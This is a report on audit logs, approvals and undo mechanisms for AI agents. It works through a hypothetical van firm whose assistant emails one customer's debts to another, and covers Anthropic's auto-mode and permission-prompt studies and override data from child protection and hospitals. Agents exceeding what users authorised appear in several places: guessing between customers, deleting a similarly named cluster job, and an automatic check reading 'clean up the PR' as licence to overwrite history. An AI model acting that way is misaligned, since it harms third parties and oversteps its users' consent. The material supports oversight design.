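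Splitting a key prevents one person from opening the log alone. Suppose the key is the digit 7. The firm could keep a random digit, say 4, and give an outside body 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. If only the last digit of the sum counts, neither part alone reveals anything about the key. Real systems use very long numbers, and some let any two of three holders rebuild the key, so the log stays readable if one holder disappears. At the van firm, the holders could be the firm, a staff representative and an outside auditor. Any two of them could also collude to read everything, and deleting B's data would require at least two of them to destroy their parts of B's key.

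Transparent decryption adds evidence of every reading. Several trustees hold parts of the key, and each uses its part only after the request to read appears in a separate append-only log. If a colleague wants to open entry 3, the trustees first check that his request is in that log, where B or a staff representative can see it. With an ordinary access log, an administrator who bypasses the server can read a file without leaving a trace. With transparent decryption, he can't decrypt the file without a logged request unless enough trustees secretly help him. Researchers have proposed the method for police access to private messages and for data from cars.

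The evidence covers only the decryption. Once the colleague has read entry 3, he can copy it and show it to others without involving the trustees. The log of requests will deter curious staff only if someone reviews it. The log is itself sensitive because it shows whose records the firm has been opening, so it should use pseudonyms.

### Who should hold the log

| Holder | Advantage at the van firm | Main weakness |
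|---|---|---|
| Provider | The firm cannot quietly change entries that count against it | The provider receives customers' data and may want to blame the firm |
| Deployer | Customers' data stays inside the firm | The firm controls evidence against itself |
| User's own device | The account manager has his own evidence | He may be able to alter it, and B's data is on another machine |
| Outside witness | Changes show without the witness reading any content | It cannot replace lost entries or notice unlogged events |

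Zhang argues that people who run an agent on their own computer, where there may be no company keeping a central log, are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what the agent did there. PunkGo protects this record from the agent, but not from anyone with full control of the computer, who can stop the program and rebuild the log. The employer usually has that control on an office laptop, but the account manager would have it on his own computer, so the firm would have reason to doubt his log unless an outsider had stored its fingerprints. PunkGo can export signed fingerprints, but it doesn't yet have an outside witness to send them to.

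*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) instead uses a program on the user's device to monitor the data that passes between the user, an agent and outside tools. Language models turn the agent's privacy policy into rules, and the program alerts the user in a browser when a data flow breaks one. The researchers argue that a log read afterwards is not enough, because users need to see privacy risks while they can still intervene. They found that many agents, including some that used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process US social security numbers with outside tools. AudAgent blocked these operations.

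AudAgent would probably not have stopped the van firm's e-mail. A policy that lets the assistant send account summaries to customers would permit the message, because the rules cover kinds of data and recipients, not whether the figures belong to the person at that address. AudAgent also finds personal data with software based on Presidio, which performed poorly with its default settings in Xu and colleagues' tests.

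Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend keeping the store of audit records separate from the agent, because if an agent records itself, its operator can later deny the evidence it gives outsiders. If one company runs both, they recommend either using an independent recorder or registering the records in an outside log. The van firm could sensibly store the encrypted content itself, send fingerprints to a witness every few minutes, and give the account manager a signed receipt for each approval. The receipt could contain a salted fingerprint of the draft, so he could hold the firm to the text he saw without taking B's figures home.

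### The drafts behind a possible standard

Both Sharif's format and the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. A draft expires after six months unless renewed. The latest version of Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. Its additions include recording before an action takes place and timestamps from an outside party. The latest version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, dated 7 September 2026, expires on 11 March 2027.

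Neither is an IETF standard. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a meeting to set up a working group on the subject, and the IETF declined on 6 July 2026. *AGTP-LOG* is an Internet-Draft too, and it leaves the definition of a witness to a later version. A supplier that advertises conformity with any of these documents is conforming to a proposal that may change or lapse.

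### What the protection costs

*AuditWeave* (2026), *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) and *Proof of Execution* (2026) also report time measurements for their prototypes. The table lists these alongside the systems already described. A microsecond (µs) is a thousandth of a millisecond (ms).

| Source | What it timed | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Adding one event to a hash chain | about 22 µs |
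| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event with all protections | 47.6 µs |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Signing, verifying, updating the chain | 102 µs, 89 µs, under 15 µs |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks for a request with one tool call | 174 µs |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Writing one audit entry | 39–56 µs in memory, 6.34 and 8.87 ms in two other environments |
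| Zhang | Checking and storing one action | 0.7–1.3 ms |
| *Proof of Execution* | Policy decision and sealed record | 2.7 ms, of which sealing takes 0.8 ms |
| *Auditable Agents*, on Aegis | Intercepting and checking one tool call | 8.3 ms |

The builders of each system measured it themselves, usually on one machine. The figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each covers different work. Aegis has one of the longest times in the table, but its 8.3 ms includes a network request, a scan of the tool call for signs of risk, and a policy check. Yuan and colleagues, who built Aegis, measured 1,000 consecutive calls, and 8.3 ms was the median. Of those calls, 5% took longer than 14.7 ms and 1% took longer than 23.1 ms.

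The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues takes about 48 µs per event in total, although they describe all of this as added time. A plain log without protection took 20.3 µs, so the protection added about 27 µs. About one event in a hundred took some 30 ms, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign its fingerprint. In *Persona-Execution Separation*, writing an entry took over a hundred times longer in the two other environments than in memory, so a firm should be wary of speeds measured only in memory.

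Even the slowest figure is small compared with the time a model takes to respond, which *Auditable Agents* puts at 1 to 30 seconds. At its median speed, Aegis would have added about 17 ms to the van firm's two tool calls, in a run that lasted 56 seconds. These timings don't include the work of managing a key for every customer, paying a witness and finding trustees who will respond when an investigator needs to open an entry.

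## Using the log to undo an agent's actions

When the account manager asks the assistant to recall its message to A, he wants to limit the damage first and find out later why the assistant chose B. To explain an error, an investigator needs the reasons for the action, such as the remark in entry 2 that B was "probably the one meant". Those reasons are not enough to undo the action, which requires the earlier value or a way to calculate it. If the assistant overwrites B's phone number and logs only its reasoning and the new number, nobody can restore the old number from the log.

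The firm can undo some actions without knowing the earlier value. If the assistant wrongly adds a £50 late fee to B's balance, the firm can subtract £50, even if B has made a payment in the meantime, so the log doesn't need to contain the balance. But the firm can't recover an overwritten phone number this way, so the harness has to save the old number before the assistant changes it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. They note that an audit log may meet only the first.

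### Five actions and what it takes to undo them

Suppose the van firm's assistant does more in the same run. It reads B's record and drafts the message to A. Because the email address in the request differs from the one in the record, it then wrongly replaces B's address in the record with A's. It sends the message and schedules a call with A about the missed payments.

| Action | What the firm needs to undo it | Is the reversal complete? | Personal data this keeps |
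|---|---|---|---|
| Read B's record | Nothing | Nothing has changed, but the trace now contains a copy of the record | None |
| Create a draft | Draft ID and version number | Yes, if nobody has edited or copied it | Almost none |
| Change B's e-mail address | Record ID, old address, version number after the change | Yes, if nobody has used or changed the address since | B's old address, even if B later asks the firm to delete it |
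| Send the message | Message ID, recipient, kinds of data disclosed | No, the firm can only send a correction | A's address, and the fact that A received B's balance and missed payments |
| Schedule a call | Event ID, whether A was invited | Yes, if the event is only in the firm's calendar | Little, but the ID leads to an event with A's name |

The order of the repairs matters. If the firm writes to B to apologise before it restores the address, the apology will go to A. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that reads the completed actions from a log, works out which ones depend on others, and reverses the dependent ones first. For instance, it would cancel the call before dealing with the message that announced it. But the apology is a new action that isn't in the log, so someone has to notice that it depends on the address.

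Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that are irreversible. They count any intended disclosure to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Task-State Governance* (2026) is more lenient and says a cancellation message can make up for a mistaken notification. That is reasonable if the notification gave the wrong time for a meeting, but if it told one client about another's debts, the client will still know about them after reading a correction. A firm therefore can't put every e-mail an agent sends in the same class.

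Waghmare and Sufi label 203 of the 536 tools in their list as changing something, and 115 of those as irreversible. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, his ratings matched only 75 of 148 labels, so the counts are rough at best.

### Four ways to recover

A write-ahead log records each action before it happens. Before changing B's address, the harness writes an entry with an ID, the old address and the new one, and marks it "incomplete". Once the entry has been saved to disk, the harness makes the change and marks the entry "complete". If the computer crashes in between, the software can find the incomplete entry and check whether the record has changed. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) uses a similar log for agents, in which each action has an ID, a time, a source, a destination and a status.

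An incomplete entry for an e-mail is harder to handle, because the agent may have sent the message just before the crash. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), trying again is safe only if there is evidence that the action did not happen, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent repeated an outside action in all 10 trials in which they rewound it to an earlier point, and in none of the 10 trials without rewinding.

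A snapshot is a copy of a file, a database or a whole system at one moment. The software makes the copy before the agent starts and restores it if something goes wrong. Nobody has to work out what the agent did, but restoring the copy also removes everything that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on short text files that an agent had edited and another writer had then changed. Restoring the snapshot erased the other writer's work in all eight cases.

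They also tried a merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, the file after it and the current file. When the agent's edit and a later edit were in different paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four cases. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The edits were made one after another, so the test does not cover two people writing at once.

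An inverse operation reverses one action without changing the others. For B's record, the harness could save the command "set the address back to the old one, but only if it is still A's address". The condition keeps the command from overwriting a later correction. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, a command of this kind restored the old value in all four cases where nobody had changed the same row again. In the two cases where someone had, it left the newer value in place.

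An inverse without such a condition can undo the wrong change. Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of files, saves changes in units called commits, and one common undo command steps back by one commit. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, this command removed the colleague's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

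A compensating action limits the harm from an irreversible action. The idea comes from databases, where a "saga" is a long job divided into steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For the van firm, before sending any message, the harness would record what to do if it went to the wrong person. After A's call, the firm would use the message ID to find the recipient, ask A to delete the message, and tell B what A had seen. The correction should not repeat B's figures, so the log needn't keep them for this purpose.

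Whichever method the firm uses, it should add the reversal to the log as a new entry. If restoring a snapshot also replaced the log with yesterday's version, the firm would repair the record but lose the evidence of what had happened to it.

### From GoEX to transactions for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for agents with an undo function. One of their examples is an assistant that sends a sensitive e-mail to the wrong person. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the proposed code beforehand, provided they can reverse the action or limit the damage.

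GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. It can hold a change open until the user confirms it, which guarantees a clean reversal but may keep other users waiting. Or a language model can write a command that reverses the change. This lets other people keep working, but the command may be wrong. GoEX tests the command on a small imitation of the database, which the model also writes. For files, GoEX uses Git or a reverse command.

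No command can undo a sent e-mail, so GoEX relies on permissions instead, such as letting an assistant read e-mail but not send it. The prototype gives an agent access only to services that the user's request mentions. That limit would not have helped the van firm, because the account manager did ask for an e-mail. The paper describes a design and reports no experiment on how often its recoveries succeed.

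Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did run such an experiment, with agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. The software records the starting state, lets an agent run up to 20 commands, and then calculates how badly the system is doing:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set how much each counts. If μ is no higher than before, the changes stay. If μ has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent works back through a stack of the commands and restores each component's earlier state. In one example from the paper, a bad repair raises μ from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15 before the next attempt.

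The researchers tested three versions on 13 problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent could first clean up after its failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between nine and three is large.

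The method depends on conditions that an office rarely meets. Only one agent may make changes at a time, and the software rejects any action that it can't undo, which would rule out sending e-mail. The method also needs a measurement that gets worse when something goes wrong. The van firm's e-mail set off no alert, so a system like STRATUS would not have undone the result.

STRATUS makes file deletion reversible by moving the file to a backup volume. That is sensible for a cloud system, but if B asked the van firm to delete a file and the firm's assistant worked this way, the firm would still have the file.

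*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with several agents that change the same data at once. Each tool has three parts. "Prepare" saves whatever a reversal will need, "exec" carries out the action, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, "prepare" copies the database's structure and rows, because the deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* tags outgoing e-mail and payments as unrecoverable, and the software holds these back until every agent that comes earlier in a fixed order has finished.

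On ten tasks in which agents competed for the same data, agents using CoAgent produced results whose correctness was within 5 per cent of that achieved by running them one after another, and they worked 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, the agents succeeded in only 13 per cent of trials. CoAgent deletes the saved values once a session is final. This is good for privacy, but CoAgent then can't repair an error that a customer reports the next morning.

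Other recent designs combine these methods. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, which takes snapshots of local data and records compensating actions for changes elsewhere. It can recover only if those actions exist and succeed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment but keeps a memory of failed attempts for the agent to use when it continues. In an office, that memory could contain a record that the agent should not have opened.

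*POLAR* (2026) argues that systems such as STRATUS let people examine how to undo an agent's actions only after the agent has acted. It proposes working this out beforehand. This would be useful at the van firm, because the approval screen could show the account manager that he could undo the change to B's record but could not take back the e-mail.

Recovery is still a small part of research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include systems that can correct only the agent's own memory or an unfinished task. Even fewer works described a way to reverse effects in the outside world.

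### What coding assistants can rewind

Coding assistants already offer an undo function, because most of their work is changing files. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, saves a checkpoint before each request from the user. The user can choose a checkpoint and restore the files, the conversation or both. The program keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days.

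The documentation lists several things that rewinding doesn't restore:

- files that the assistant changed with a shell command instead of its editing tools
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents to which it can pass part of a task
- changes that people or other sessions make, unless they affect the same files
- files that are links to other files

A user may easily overlook the gap for shell commands, because the assistant can edit a file with or without them. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* lists the same gap for another coding assistant. Anthropic advises people to keep using version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

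Anthropic's software kit for developers building agents has a similar function, which copies each file before one of the editing tools changes it. Rewinding restores the changed files and deletes those the agent created, but leaves the conversation unchanged. If the agent had copied B's diagnosis into a new file, rewinding would delete the file, but the diagnosis would remain in the conversation.

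OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs every file that its tools create, change or delete, and can undo up to 50 of these operations during a session. It also writes the log to disk but carries on working if that fails, so the saved log may be incomplete. This is acceptable for a convenience function, but not for an audit log.

At the van firm, functions like these could bring back a spreadsheet, but they would not restore B's address in the customer database, recall the e-mail or cancel the call.

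### Keeping less personal data for recovery

The reduced logs that work well for diagnosis are of little use for undoing an agent's actions. An entry such as "Record owner does not match request" may show where the fault is, but nobody can restore an address from it. A pseudonym such as 7f3 helps only if someone keeps the value it replaced. The firm can keep the old value in a separate store, like other sensitive content, and delete it sooner than the log.

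Earlier values can be stored on the user's own device. Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of an e-mail before an agent deletes it. Local copies can also help recover drafts. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by closing browser tabs that contained unfinished text. A form that saved every change in the browser's storage recovered the exact text in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Without saving, reopening the tab restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted-text editor was lost in all three.

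Fewer people can read a copy on the account manager's laptop than one in a central log. But the copy may be gone if the error is discovered after he has left the firm or replaced the laptop. If B asks the firm to delete the old address, somebody has to find every laptop that has it. The laptop also has no record of what colleagues have since changed in the customer database, so the software must check the current record before it restores anything.

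The firm could instead store B's old address centrally, encrypt it with a separate key, and destroy the key after a week. The log would keep the record ID, the time and the version number after the change. For a week, an authorised person could reverse the change with one command. If B complained a month later, the log would show that the assistant had replaced the address, but the firm would have to ask B for the old one by some means other than e-mail.

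If a colleague has changed the record in the meantime, its version number no longer matches and the software should stop. Somebody then has to decide which address is right, and may need the old value to do so. Another system may have copied A's address from B's record, perhaps for invoices. Restoring the original record would not correct that copy, so the log should also show which systems copied the address.

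For e-mail, the best option is often to delay sending. If the van firm holds each message for fifteen minutes, the account manager can cancel it before anyone outside the firm sees it, and the firm doesn't need to keep extra data to undo the sending. While in the queue, the message exposes B no more than entry 4 already does.

A delay helps only if someone notices the error before the message is sent. A didn't phone until the next morning, and the account manager had no reason to look at the message again after he approved it. Having the harness check whose account the figures came from would have been more useful than the fifteen-minute delay. The facts can also change during a delay. If a customer pays an overdue bill while a reminder is in the queue, a message that was correct when approved will be wrong when it is sent. The harness should therefore check the record's version number again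 just before sending, and ask for a new approval if it has changed.

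## What approvals and overrides show in practice

A second approval helps only if the account manager reads the message again. Entry 5 in the van firm's log shows that he approved the first draft, but not that he read it. Researchers can study how carefully people read by counting how often they approve and refuse over many sessions, or by planting a mistake and seeing who notices. Anthropic has published results from both methods for its coding assistant, Claude Code.

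### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The company can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It can't reliably link requests into sessions on its public API, which connects customers' own software to the model, so there it examined 998,481 tool calls individually.

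Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

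Anthropic concludes that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting. The data fit both readings, because an uninterrupted turn looks the same in the log whether or not the user was watching. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

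An interruption is a kind of override, but it does not always mean that the agent made a mistake, so counting every interruption as an error would overstate the agent's errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had enough help already (7 per cent), wanted to do the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their minds about the task (5 per cent).

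The API figures are harder to interpret because they rely on Claude's classifications. Claude judged that 73 per cent of tool calls had a person involved in some way. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but that it sometimes saw a person where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls seemed irreversible, and Anthropic gives an e-mail to a customer as an example. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can run the result to see if it works, whereas the van firm's account manager had no such test for a balance.

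### How Anthropic summarises conversations it does not read

Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data themselves, for privacy reasons. They used a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe and that the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software counts simpler things, such as the number of turns.
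2. The software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information.
6. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from a broad category to a narrow one.

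The first step might reduce the account manager's conversation to "send a customer an account summary". This would remove his son's hospital stay and B's debts, but also the fact that the request and the lookup concerned different people. If thousands of users had the same problem, and a researcher had asked about it, a cluster about wrong customer records might appear. A single case would not get past the third step. Tamkin and colleagues accept that the tool is no use for finding rare events, even serious ones.

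The tool can describe overall usage accurately and still misclassify individual conversations. It sorted 94 per cent of 19,476 synthetic chats into the correct categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent of real conversations did not clearly match the description of their cluster. An error of that size hardly affects an estimate of how many people use Claude for e-mail, but it makes the results too unreliable to justify disciplining an employee. The appendix also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, however small.

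Errors like these are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three outside research groups that used the tool in 2026 had to test their questions on a public collection of chats instead. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories with real Claude users.

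How well the summaries protect those users is disputed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the three groups' data and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz argue in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that layers of protection are not enough without a formal guarantee.

Anthropic sets some of this protection aside when it has to act against someone. It promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that research with the tool never analyses a specific person's or customer's behaviour. In safety investigations, however, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated staff may read the flagged conversations. The van firm would likewise need the original entries to answer A's complaint.

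### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts in new sessions on several of its plans, and used figures on approvals to justify the change. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the change, since it also reports that customers get more work done in auto mode.

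Users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97. The same users were also willing to refuse, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work.

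Part of the difference may come from which decisions people think are theirs to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A user who rejects a plan may want something else built, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns a detail the user has already left to the agent.

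Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to distinguish attentive approval from habit. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

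Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so they would have added little as a second check. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but notes that the automatic check still lets 11 per cent through.

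Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people, not the same person over time. The drop still fits the common experience of clicking through a long series of similar requests.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that usually makes people more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the van firm's draft had the right name at the top and a plausible balance. So 13.6 per cent is not an estimate of how many account managers would catch a wrong e-mail. The experiment does give the firm reason to doubt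 that "approve" means "read and understood", particularly late in a long session. The firm could log how many prompts the person had already answered that day without recording anything about customers.

Anthropic's other comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

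The review covered only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. People who decline may do more confidential work, and the review has no data on them. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The planted command is better evidence because the testers and the automatic check evaluated identical commands.

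### What the person had agreed to

An approval in a log may be much older than the action it permits. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If the log records all permitted actions as "approved", an investigator can't distinguish a decision made at the time from a setting chosen months earlier. The entry should therefore show whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic check allowed the action.

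Even a recent approval may not cover what the agent did. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, a group of shared computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. The van firm's assistant made a similar guess between two customers with the same surname. The account manager had asked for customer A's summary, which did not authorize the assistant to open customer B's record.

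Automatic checks also misjudge what a user has approved. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, auto mode's check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval as consent to a much larger action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

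The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves the results out because they may contain text written to manipulate the check. At the van firm, the check would receive a request about A and a lookup by account number, but not the returned record that shows whose number it was, so it could easily approve.

The difference between human and model approvals will soon matter outside programming. In an update of 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. In many future logs, the entry before a sent e-mail will record a model's decision to allow it. The log should label that decision as the model's, or readers may assume that an employee reviewed the e-mail.

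### Overrides of a faulty score

Someone who overrides a system has to disagree with it, and a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows that such disagreements can reveal a fault. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked the riskiest cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave those cases uninvestigated. Because of a technical fault, the tool calculated some scores from incorrect data, often zeros where the records contained something else.

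De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. After investigation, the county offered services in more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

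They could do this because they had heard the call, could open the county's records, which still held the correct data, and had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who joined after the tool was introduced would do as well. The van firm's account manager saw only the draft, so the lack of an override there is very weak evidence that the assistant was right.

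A single override is weak evidence of a fault. Staff left 34 per cent of all mandatory cases uninvestigated, often when the score was correct, because a score is only one consideration. The rate was higher, 43 per cent, among cases marked mandatory by mistake, and that difference was the useful signal. The researchers could detect it because they knew the correct scores. A firm with only its own log could not, but it could look for kinds of request that users override unusually often and inspect those first. It would also need an outcome measure that does not come from the system itself. *Better Together?* (2025), a later randomised trial in child protection, used such a measure, tracking suspected maltreatment through hospital records.

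### Millions of overrides in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as harmful drug interactions, and it logs when they override a warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors in one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. In the earlier studies it cites, override rates ranged from 58 to 96 per cent.

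Frequent overrides were mostly a sign of poor alerts for the drugs studied in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022). Researchers reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts, some overridden and some not, and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3 per cent, clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure does not apply to alerts in general.

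Some alerts appear at the wrong moment or to the wrong person, and telling doctors to read them more carefully would not help. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that tells doctors to verify a patient's list of home medicines. It appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Another alert, meant for hospital admissions, appears when an outpatient clinician merely opens the record.

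*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) shows that asking people for a reason can be a very poor way to tell sensible overrides from careless ones. It examined a log of about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose from a menu of eleven reasons when they overrode an alert.

| What the log gave as the reason | Share of overrides |
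|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.7% |
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| Free text | under 0.5% |

The most common reason given for an override identifies who agreed to it but not why. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68 per cent were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the others were informative, including one that referred to the hospital's protocol for a complication of diabetes.

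A compulsory reason box at the van firm would probably fill up with the same sort of thing. The firm would learn more from what people did next. If the account manager had cancelled the draft, opened B's account and then asked for A's again, those steps would have explained the override without a typed reason. A reason is still worth asking for when the log doesn't show one, for example after a customer has phoned, but the firm should treat it as something written in a hurry.

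### Whether being logged changes behaviour

None of these studies compared people whose decisions were logged with people whose decisions were not, so they can't show whether logging makes people more or less willing to override. The closest evidence is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research on aircraft cockpits, in which having to answer to others for a decision (social accountability) reduced automation bias, the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. A log that somebody reads might have a similar effect. But Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, so a vague sense of being watched may not be enough.

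The effect probably depends on what the employer does with the log. If the van firm ranks staff by how many requests they complete, each cancelled draft counts against the account manager, so he has a reason to approve. If it punishes him for every mistake he approved, he has a reason to cancel anything unusual, including correct messages. Allegheny's staff overrode a third of the mandatory cases, although they had to go to a supervisor for each override. Requiring this extra step therefore does not always stop people, but we don't know how many more cases they would have overridden without it.

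Users may also object to having their conversations analyzed, even in aggregate. Tamkin and colleagues expect some people to find a tool like Clio invasive and to trust the company less, but they did not survey users about this.

A firm could test fairly cheaply how managers' access to override records affects its staff. It would tell some randomly chosen teams that managers will see each person's overrides, and tell the others that only an investigator will see them, after a complaint. It would then plant the same harmless errors in both groups' drafts, keep those drafts from customers, and count the errors people caught and the correct drafts they refused. Without such a test, a falling override rate is ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.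 The higher success rate suggests that the fall in interventions was progress. A firm that knew only that interventions had fallen could not rule out that its staff had become afraid to intervene.

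## What deployed assistants keep and what the law requires

The van firm can examine an approval months later only if somebody recorded it and kept the record. Whether the record still exists depends on which assistant the firm bought and how its administrator set it up. Providers publish their terms but change them often, so those described below may have changed since the dates given.

### How long providers keep prompts and outputs

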